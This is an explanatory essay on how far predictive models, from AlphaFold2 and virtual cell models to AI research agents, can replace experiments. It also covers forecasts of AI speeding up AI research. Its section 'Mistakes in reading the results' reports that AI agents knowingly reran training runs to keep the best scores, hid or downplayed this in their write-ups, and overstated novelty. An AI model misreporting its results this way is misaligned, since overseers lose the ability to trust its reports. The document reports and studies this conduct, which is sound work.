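An error of 2 Å matters little for comparing the overall shapes of distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist designing a molecule to fit a pocket. Suppose 20 amino acids line the pocket, each with a confidence above 90. If their errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were within 2 Å would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Errors probably cluster in particular regions, so the true chance is likely to be higher, but the chemist would still want to check the prediction.

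The side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, had errors too. About 7% of those predicted with at least moderate confidence clearly contradicted the maps. The figure was 2% when the researchers compared pairs of measured structures. Predictions were no more reliable for the amino acids that the original papers had singled out for discussion, with 53 of 733 contradicting the maps.

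These results are compatible with the high scores at CASP. GDT_TS measures only the protein's backbone and gives full credit for any position within 1 Å, so it misses many errors that matter to a drug designer. Predictions with a confidence above 90 also cover only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the others lie in flexible regions that experiments often can't resolve either.

### Why laboratories kept solving structures

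The simplest explanation for the flat total is that a predicted structure leaves out much of what experimenters want to know. AlphaFold2 usually predicts one shape for an isolated protein, but real proteins move, and they change shape when they bind a drug, a metal or another protein. An experimenter can measure the shape under whichever of these conditions matters. AlphaFold3 can include some bound molecules, but the CASP16 results show that the measurement is still needed.

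This explanation is consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that laboratories did not move towards poorly predicted proteins, because AlphaFold2's confidence score describes the protein alone. If laboratories switched from measuring well-predicted proteins by themselves to measuring the same proteins with drugs attached, their work would change considerably but the average score would stay the same. A better test would be to count how many new structures include a drug or a partner protein, or show a second shape.

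Habit may also play a part. Structural biologists have spent years learning to solve structures, and many have permanent jobs, so they may continue after the results have stopped being worth the cost. Hill and Stein think that steady publication in leading journals is some evidence against this, but it is not strong, because the experts who review such papers are often structural biologists themselves. The same interest could have influenced Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), also structural biologists, who argue in the editorial *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that experiments are still needed. Terwilliger and colleagues work in the field too, but they base their case on measured errors that other people can check.

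Third, it may be too early to see a decline. Hill and Stein's count of structures ends less than three years after the release, and the median structure reaches the archive 11 months after researchers collect the data. This left enough time for laboratories to start different projects, but perhaps not for funders to close facilities or students to choose other careers. The short follow-up matters more for the drug results, because it takes years for new findings about a protein's role in disease to lead to a search for drugs.

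Making experiments easier can also lead laboratories to run more of them. If predicted templates make a structure quicker to finish, a laboratory may take on proteins it once considered too difficult. AlphaFold2 could then have replaced some experiments and made others worthwhile, leaving the total about the same.

Of these explanations, missing information has the most direct support, because researchers have measured what the predictions get wrong. Habit is harder to rule out, because the value of an additional structure is hard to measure. Laboratories would have another reason to continue experiments even if they trusted every single-protein prediction. Programs are weakest on RNA, antibodies and bound drugs, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect new measurements of proteins with bound molecules to help improve the programs.

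## Predicting cell responses, and how many experiments a model saves

AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of a single molecule. Several research groups now want to build programs, called virtual cells, that predict how a whole cell will react to a drug or the loss of a gene. With an accurate virtual cell, a laboratory could test thousands of interventions on a computer instead of running the experiments.

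Most of the work so far is on a narrower task, predicting how altering one gene changes the activity of the others. A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so counting the copies shows how active each gene is. Biologists switch off one gene, or turn it up or down (a perturbation), and measure the effect on all the others. The usual assay, Perturb-seq, does this for many genes at once by using CRISPR to alter different genes in different cells and then reading each cell's RNA separately. A virtual cell model takes the readings from unaltered cells and the name of a gene, and predicts the readings after that gene is altered. Its output is a list of up to about 20,000 numbers, most of which should barely differ from the readings in unaltered cells.

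### Four simple guesses

A model is useful only if its predictions are better than the guesses a laboratory could make without it. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with such guesses. Five were foundation models, which developers first train on readings from a very large number of cells and then adapt to particular tasks.

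| Baseline | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No change | The readings stay as they were in unaltered cells |
| Additive | Altering two genes together has the sum of their separate effects |
| Mean | Every new perturbation gives the average of all the perturbations in the training data |
| Linear model | The mean, plus a weighted sum based on ten numbers describing the altered gene and ten describing the gene being read |

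The first test used leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other 62 pairs. The additive baseline adds together the separate effects of the two genes in a pair. For example, if a gene's log activity is 5.0 in unaltered cells, 6.0 when gene A is turned up and 5.5 when gene B is, the baseline predicts 5.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 6.5 when both are. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline, which doesn't use any data on pairs.

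The additive baseline sums the separate effects of two genes, so it can never predict a surprise, such as two genes that cancel each other out. About 4% of the readings differed enough from the sum to count as surprises, and a model that found them would be valuable even if its average error were large. None of the seven models was better at finding them than the no-change baseline, which in effect predicts a surprise wherever the sum of the separate effects is large.

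The second test used genes that were not altered in any of the models' training data. Two of the seven models could not be tested this way, and none of the other five consistently beat the mean or the linear model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to review their code, so incorrect use of the models is unlikely to explain the result.

Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they compared their models with weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it with an older deep-learning model, the no-change guess and a method that spreads effects through a network of genes. It did not include the mean, which is hard to beat. In *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, the average over all altered cells did about as well as three established models.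 Many perturbations set off the same general reactions, such as stress, and an average captures these. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, by Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at the drug company Pfizer, also reported a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep-learning methods.

In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' second test, their own linear model consistently beat every other approach when its descriptions of the altered genes came from perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Pretraining on unaltered cells gave only a small benefit.

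### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, runs an annual contest modelled on CASP, the blind test of protein structure predictions. For the first contest, it altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training and kept the rest secret. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025), more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions and more than 300 made a final entry. The models did not consistently outperform simple baselines across all the metrics.

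The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined a pretrained deep-learning model with classical statistics, such as how often each gene had responded to perturbations in the training data. They reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. The third-placed team used a statistical method that combined results from other cell lines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry that used a type of model from 1970, led for a while and finished 15th. Altos Labs won a separate prize, for doing well on seven metrics, with a deep-learning model.

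The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. Each team's final score was the average of its scores on three metrics, each running from 0 (no better than the mean baseline) to 1 (a perfect prediction). The first metric was the average absolute error. The second measured whether each prediction was closer to the true result for its own gene than to the results for other genes. The third compared lists of the genes that had changed.

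Almost every model did worse than the baseline on absolute error. That score could not fall below 0, so a team lost nothing by making its error even larger, and doing so could help on the second metric. Suppose altering gene A raises a reading by 2 units and altering gene B raises it by 0.5. A prediction of 2 for gene A is exactly right, and it is 1.5 units closer to A's result than to B's. A prediction of 20 is far too high, but it is also 1.5 units closer to A's. With thousands of readings, exaggerated predictions often scored better than cautious ones.

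In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the contestant Lapierre calculates that the winner's absolute error was more than 37 times the baseline's, yet the lowest among the top ten. If scores could have gone below zero, all of the top 50 would have had negative totals. Lapierre also split the real cells in half and scored one half as a prediction of the other. It got only about 39% on the list of changed genes, because random fluctuations had put many almost inactive genes on the list. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics reports that suitably transformed random data sometimes scored better than the top models.

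The contest is therefore poor evidence about which model was best, but it better supports the conclusion that a blind test needs a good scoring method as well as hidden answers.

### New cell lines in 2026

The second contest tested something closer to what laboratories need. Many human cells are difficult or impossible to alter in the laboratory, so a virtual cell would be most useful if it could carry results over from cells that are easier to work with. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six cell lines they had never seen altered, three for practice and three for the final ranking. Arc released readings from unaltered cells and a list of genes, but no training set. Teams could use any other data they had, and Arc ranked them on six metrics instead of three.

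Arc announced the results in November. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.335, and a team from the drug company Xaira was third with 0.326. The next four teams were close behind.

Most of the leading teams started with results from real experiments. Of the 300 genes in the test, 298 already had results from two other cell lines, so a team could look up those results and adjust them for the new cells. Illumina had its own collection, covering more than 200 cell lines, and used statistical methods to decide how much weight to give each past experiment. FlowState assembled 222 public datasets and put much of its effort into making them comparable. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it too combined the model's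 output with past experiments and corrected the result statistically.

Illumina's large lead suggests that more perturbation data helps, though its methods also differed. FlowState's second place is evidence that a team can do well with public data and no foundation model.

In its own analysis, Arc found that the models were poor at predicting how responses differ between cell lines. When biologists altered the same gene in different lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The ten leading models in the practice round predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little beyond simply using the measurement from another cell line.

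The models also predicted too many changes. In the practice cell lines, altering a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included every gene that really changed, more than 90% of the predictions would be false. A biologist following up the affected genes would still have a lot of lab work to do.

### Where better models do help

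In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) argue that the early comparisons used too little data. Their team at the company GenBio AI tested more than 600 models. They also found no clear benefit from foundation models on the leukaemia dataset from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' first test. But on a larger dataset, with four cell lines and about 2,000 altered genes in each, some models did much better than the baselines.

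The models differed mainly in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe each gene. To predict the effect of altering a new gene, a simple program found the genes with the most similar embeddings and averaged their measured effects. In one cell line, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

The best embeddings came from existing knowledge, such as databases of which proteins interact. Embeddings from foundation models trained on cell readings did less well, although some clearly beat a standard statistical summary of the data. More elaborate programs did not outperform the simple averaging. GenBio AI tested some of its own models, but they did not perform best. The study therefore supports using good embeddings more than it supports using large models of cells.

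The strongest recent result for a large model comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind and its collaborators. They trained a language model on readings from 564 million cells, first subtracting the mean response so the model learned only how each response differs from it. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal that experimental noise allows any model to recover, compared with 33% for the mean and 31% for the best published model that covers a similar range of tasks. A large model can now beat the mean, but the mean still gets two-thirds of CellGemma's score and requires almost no computing.

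Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to search for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells attack. They screened every gene and 15,000 compounds on a computer, then tested promising candidates in the laboratory. Some of the compounds increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. This is a practical success, but mainly in choosing experiments, since the researchers still measured the effects of the promising compounds in the laboratory.

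### Which score to believe

Much of the disagreement about these models comes from the choice of metric. Suppose altering a gene changes 5 of 100 other genes by one unit each. A baseline that predicts no change misses all five, for a total error of 5. A model that predicts one-unit changes in seven genes and gets three right has a total error of 6, because it misses two real changes and predicts four false ones. The model is worse by absolute error but far more useful to a biologist looking for affected genes.

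The opposite can happen with correlation, which ignores the overall size of the predicted changes. In *OCCAM* (2026), one model had the best correlation with measured changes in stem cells it had not trained on. But on those cells, it and the four other deep-learning models compared each had an absolute error at least ten times that of using the average of unaltered cells. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *VCBench* on cells from blood donors unlike those in the training data. All nine had correlations above 0.9, but their lists of the 50 most affected genes had an overlap score of only about 0.35 with the real lists.

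Other comparisons still favour simple methods. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a basic linear model beat every deep-learning variant on one large dataset. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, used predictions to infer which genes control which others. Three older models did no better than a simple regression. Arc's own model, STATE, was the first to beat it clearly, but still missed more than half of the real links. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. The models do worst at predicting the sizes of the changes, which a laboratory needs to be right if it wants to skip experiments.

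### How many measurements a prediction is worth

A model that is too inaccurate to replace every experiment can still replace some of them. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much switching off a gene slows a cell's growth, on average, across 10,000 genes. It has a model's prediction for every gene but can measure only 100 of them, chosen at random. For those 100 genes, the predictions average 28% and the measurements average 22%, so the model seems to overestimate by about 6 percentage points. The predictions for all 10,000 genes average 30%, and subtracting 6 points gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

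Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Its general form is

estimate = average measurement + λ × (average prediction for all cases − average prediction for the measured cases)

The example used λ = 1, which gives 22 + (30 − 28) = 24. A smaller λ gives the model less influence, and λ = 0 ignores it. If σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, n of them alone give an average with a variance of σ²/n. With the best choice of λ, and predictions for every case of interest, the variance falls to σ²(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between predictions and measurements. The laboratory therefore learns as much as it would from

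effective sample = n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Effective sample from 100 measurements | Measurements needed to match 1,000 without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 | 20 |

A model must be very accurate to save a large share of the measurements. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of them. If 1,000 measurements would be needed without a model, improving the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the number still needed from 190 to 20.

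These figures are upper limits. If the laboratory wants to know about a much larger population but has predictions for only 1,000 members of it, 100 measurements at a correlation of 0.9 give the precision of 369 measurements without a model, not 526. A poor choice of λ can even make the estimate less precise than using no model. Suppose a model's correlation is 0.5 but its predictions vary twice as much as the real values, which is plausible given how virtual cell models exaggerate. With λ = 1 instead of the best value, 0.25, the variance would be three times as large as with no model, so 100 measurements would give the precision of only 33.

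In liver cancer cells, the predictions in *OCCAM* had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured changes. At r = 0.4, a model would save 16% of the measurements. This is only a rough estimate for *OCCAM*, because its correlation was calculated across different readings within each perturbation, whereas r here is calculated across different cases. Experimental noise partly explains the low correlation, since the reported reproducibility of the measurements was only 0.37. If that is the correlation between two equally noisy repeats, even a perfect model would reach only √0.37, or about 0.61.

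### Why some measurements have to remain

The formula multiplies real measurements, so it can't be applied without any. Correlation also isn't affected by a constant error. If every prediction were exactly 10 points too high, the correlation would still be 1. Finding the error would require measurements, though a few would be enough to correct it.

The laboratory also needs measurements to estimate r, and they have to come from the cases it now cares about. A model with a correlation of 0.9 in leukaemia cells may not do as well in brain cancer cells. The measured cases should also be a random sample. If an algorithm picked the 100 genes with the largest predicted effects, the model's average error on them might be quite different from its average error on the other 9,900, and the correction would be wrong. Measurements from a search for the best candidate are therefore poorly suited to checking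 a model.

Finally, averages are easier to estimate than individual cases. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the actual effects, the uncertainty about one gene's effect is still √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of what it would be without the model. At a correlation of 0.99, it is 14%. A company deciding whether to spend years on one gene would probably still measure that gene's effect.

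### What proteins had that cells lack

AlphaFold2 had a well-defined target. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and researchers agreed on what a correct answer looked like. A cell's response, by contrast, depends on the cell type, how strongly the gene was altered and how long the biologists waited before measuring. Lapierre points out that cells are always changing, while most of the data are single snapshots. Biologists also already had many uses for protein structures, but it is less clear what someone could do with a correct list of gene readings.

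AlphaFold2's developers also had a large archive of past results in a standard form. Virtual cell developers have far more raw data, but much of it describes unaltered cells, and results from different laboratories aren't always compatible. Mao and colleagues predicted responses in one leukaemia dataset using other datasets from the same cell line. Adding one dataset to the training data improved all six of their measures on average, but adding another from the same earlier study made all six worse. When they adjusted the datasets beforehand to agree on unaltered cells, they predicted the right direction for between 61% and 63% of changes, up from 57%.

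New cases have to resemble the training data for a model to predict them well. AlphaFold2 could draw on the evolutionary relatives that most proteins have, but cell lines have no comparable set of relatives. When Mao and colleagues tested models on cancer cell lines chosen to be unlike the training ones, the overlap between predicted and real lists of affected genes was 21% lower than with randomly chosen lines. The correlation fell by only 3%, so anyone checking only the correlation would have missed most of the problem. In the 2026 contest, the models did noticeably worse on a brain cancer line in which altering a gene typically changed 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final lines.

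The last condition is a blind test, and virtual-cell research is catching up on this. Arc's contest keeps its answers secret, and its second round used a broader set of metrics. But CASP had been running for more than 25 years before AlphaFold2 did well in it, and its main score measured something biologists already wanted.

A model that meets all of these conditions will be accurate, but laboratories may keep measuring, as they did after AlphaFold2, if they want to know things the model doesn't predict. To replace an experiment, a model has to predict everything, or nearly everything, the experiment was meant to find out.

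### The same conditions in materials science

Materials scientists use machine learning to speed up simulations. To predict how a material behaves, they calculate the energy of its atoms and the forces between them from quantum mechanics, usually with a method called density functional theory. In the method's standard form, a calculation with ten times as many atoms takes roughly 1,000 times as long. A neural network trained on finished calculations can estimate the same energies and forces, and its running time grows only about tenfold for the same increase in atoms.

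These calculations are good candidates for replacement by a network because the same arrangement of atoms gives the same answer every time, and researchers can produce as many consistent examples as their computers allow. They can also test the network at any time by running the full calculation on an arrangement it has not seen. The network is most likely to fail on unfamiliar cases. For example, a network trained mostly on stable crystals may go wrong when a simulated material melts or cracks, because the atoms are in positions that were rare in its training data. Researchers can check a few steps of the simulation with the full method and retrain the network if its results have drifted from the full method's.

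However, the network replaces a calculation, while researchers need to know about real materials. Critics said the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets ignored the disorder in real crystals. A network that reproduced such calculations perfectly would propose the same doubtful compounds. Suppose a network has a correlation of 0.99 with the calculations, the calculations have a correlation of 0.7 with laboratory measurements, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. The network's correlation with the laboratory measurements is then 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69. When estimating an average, it could save 98% of the calculations but only 48% of the laboratory measurements.

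## The three levers in the debate over rapid AI progress

AI research is experimental too. To test an idea for training language models, researchers usually train one small model with the change and another without it, then compare their scores. A company has to divide its computer chips among these experiments, training its next product and serving current customers. Some forecasters think AI will soon speed up this research enormously, even if the supply of chips hardly grows. Their case depends on how much AI can learn from each experiment.

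### The argument and the first evidence for it

The argument starts with AI systems taking over the coding, planning and analysis that human researchers do now, which in effect gives a company a huge number of fast researchers. Its supply of chips grows more slowly, because chips need factories and power stations, so experiments stay scarce. Extra researchers are then of little use unless they can learn more from each experiment. The argument's last premise is that AI will get better at learning from experiments faster than new ideas become harder to find. If so, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

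Automation has already begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

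In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace of progress requires finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

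This calculation assumes that AI gave Anthropic more labour but didn't make its experiments more informative. To find better algorithms 2.5 times as fast, the company would need 2.5², or about six times, as much labour. But if AI had also doubled what the company learned from each experiment, it would need only (2.5/2)², or about 1.6 times, as much. Either explanation fits the overall pace, so METR's estimate is evidence that AI speeds up research but not that it has improved any of the three levers.

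### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a model that does separate them to some extent. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, automated coding makes a company faster at carrying out experiments, while better research taste makes the experiments more valuable. The model multiplies the two:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

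Throughput depends on coding labour and the computing power available for experiments. Taste covers "setting research directions, selecting experiments, and learning from experiments", so it combines choosing experiments with interpreting data. Building predictive models is not a separate category, so a forecast that made an experiment unnecessary would have to count as better taste or higher throughput.

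Combining experiment choice and data interpretation into a single taste score makes the model simpler, but an AI system that interprets results well and chooses dull experiments could get the same score as one that chooses good experiments and interprets the results badly. A company could fix the first system's weakness by letting people choose its experiments, but that wouldn't fix the second's.

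In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand has a taste of 3.7, which means the best in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The model assumes that AI can continue along the same curve. The best in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 45, before any allowance for the limits of intelligence. Nobody has seen a researcher that good, and the evidence for the curve's shape within the human range includes a survey with only 12 responses.

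Whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating depends on a race between two rates. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much can be done with a given amount of computing power. With coding and chips held fixed, the model reduces to

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

Here m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of S, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If m is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by 7%, so progress feeds on itself. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. If m is 0.4 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%.

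If only taste improves, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20% longer than the one before under the median settings from December 2025. But successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each took less than 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 26 years at the median setting and just over three years at a ratio of 0.7. Small errors in guesses about taste can therefore change the forecast greatly.

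### A ceiling when experiments stay scarce

Sceptics object that no amount of labour can make up for a lack of experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a version of this objection that borrows a formula from economics:

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour is all the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do, and experiments is the computing power available for running experiments. Both start at 1, so the pace also starts at 1. The halves in the formula give them equal weight. The number ρ measures how easily one can substitute for the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(labour × experiments), which is the version Cotra uses, and enough labour can produce any pace. When ρ is below 0, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) while experiments stays at 1.

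At ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 32, so even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress only 32 times faster. Epoch AI, a research group, used a ρ of about −0.4, based on an estimate for American manufacturing. That value gives a ceiling of less than six, and a ρ of −1 gives a ceiling of two.

The levers matter because they act on the scarce input. The table uses ρ = −0.2 and compares today's experiments with ones each worth six of today's.

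| Labour | Pace with today's experiments | Pace if each experiment is worth six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 41 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 192 |

With labour unchanged, better experiments raise the pace of research 2.3-fold, slightly less than a tenfold increase in labour would. They are far more valuable when labour is abundant, and they raise the maximum pace sixfold. The factor of six is only an illustration, taken from the median gain reported for self-driving laboratories.

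The speedup also depends on which inputs are saved. The figure of 2.3 applies when only computing power goes further, as when a company finds a way to run each experiment on a sixth of the chips but still has to write the code for every run. If the company instead avoids five useless experiments out of six, it saves coding as well as chips, so the pace immediately rises sixfold. The AI Futures Model uses this second assumption when it multiplies taste by throughput.

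*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling than the manufacturing estimates imply. Economists typically estimated ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while the forecasts involve increases of many thousandfold. Their data also covered increases in the number of workers rather than in their ability. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

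A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these remain scarce. The essay argues that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against an extreme version of the objection, but it leaves open how much faster progress would have been with more large experiments.

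A commenter on the essay points out that the formula treats labour and experiments alike, so with ρ at −0.4, unlimited computing power would also raise the pace less than sixfold if labour stayed fixed. The computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers has grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold, so it would be an odd coincidence if the two inputs were exactly balanced today, as assumed in the calculation.

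The essay concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of experiments would make little difference early on. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, which raises the pace to 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and to 3.2 at ρ = 0, but for a thousandfold increase the figures are 10 and 32. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even if METR is right, a company with about ten times its former labour would barely have noticed the ceiling of 32 that applies at ρ = −0.2.

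### How well AI chooses its own experiments

Some researchers tried to measure the taste of three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, directly. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning and ranked them by how quickly other papers cited them. The models were given a short summary of each paper's core idea and judged the papers in pairs. All three were about equally poor at predicting the ranking, even though they could have read about the papers in training. When Gemini was given the full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one. The experiment is weak evidence about taste because citations also depend on fashion and reputation, and no human experts attempted the task for comparison.

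*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more realistic test at Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human-designed method that neither had seen. In SDPO, a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

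On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 found no improvement.

Epoch AI then made the task easier by testing models that could already know the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in another trial Fable 5 received its text. None of them matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, although the method is known to work. Poor ideas therefore can't fully explain the earlier failures. These models also struggled to carry out an idea and to work out why an experiment failed. However, the test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than those of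 a year ago would have.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less clearly defined task. They took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 for calls to Claude Opus 4.8, and further money for experiments. The people who had written the papers graded the agents' work and rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

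The agents could do all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions close to those of the human researchers. They were worse at choosing specific experiments. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. The main problem for these agents was that they didn't know what to do with the resources they had, not that experiments were scarce.

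Two papers are too few for a general conclusion. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They also list narrower tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as training a small language model faster. In those tasks a program scores each attempt immediately, so an agent can improve by trying many variations and needs less judgement about which question to ask.

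These failures don't contradict METR's estimate of faster progress. Anthropic's researchers can choose the directions and check the conclusions while AI does the engineering, which the agents did well. Anthropic also has newer models. But if the work is divided this way, most of the gain so far has probably come from throughput.

### Mistakes in reading the results

Sol and Fable 5 also misreported their results. When they struggled to improve their scores, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so keeping only the best ones exaggerates a method's benefit.

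Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models recognised this and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for ...", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both models also overstated how novel their methods were. People therefore have to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

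The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made a different mistake. They treated experiments too small to detect an effect as evidence that there was none. If a change improves a score by two points on average and the comparison has a standard error of two points, the result will pass the usual 5% threshold only about 17% of the time. An agent that discards every idea that fails such a test will lose about five out of six improvements of this size.

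Both agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for review, and none of the dozens of reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers were fairly good at finding faults in the evidence, and human experts later raised many of the same problems. But the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing, instead of running better experiments.

Neither study isolates interpretation, because the agents chose their own experiments and some of their bad conclusions may have followed from bad data.

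### Forecasting large runs from small ones

AI researchers already use predictive models to avoid expensive experiments. As a language model's training run grows, the model's prediction error, or loss, usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Researchers can train a few small models, fit the curve and extend it to predict a larger model's loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

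A simple version of the curve is

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing power, the floor is the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b come from the small runs. Suppose runs of size 1, 10 and 100 give losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 above the floor. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the remaining loss, so a run of size 10,000 should end 0.41 above the floor. The three small runs together cost about 1% as much as the large one.

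The company will probably still train the large model, because that is the product it wants to sell. What it can skip is a large trial run for each method that it decides against. Those savings depend on forecasting the right winner. Suppose a second method starts at 1.10 but loses a quarter of its remaining loss with each tenfold increase:

| Size of run | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
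| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

A researcher who compared the two methods only at sizes 1 and 10 would choose the first. Fitting a curve to those readings would correctly identify the second as better. But if the second method's reading at size 10 were just 5% too high, the curve would forecast 0.42 for the large run, and the researcher would reject the better method.

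AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were uncertain how far many small experiments could replace large ones. Some algorithms work at large scales but not at small ones, and a curve fitted to small runs is unlikely to reveal this. Loss is also only a proxy for what developers want, so they may forecast it accurately and still not know whether the model will be good at research or pleasant to use.

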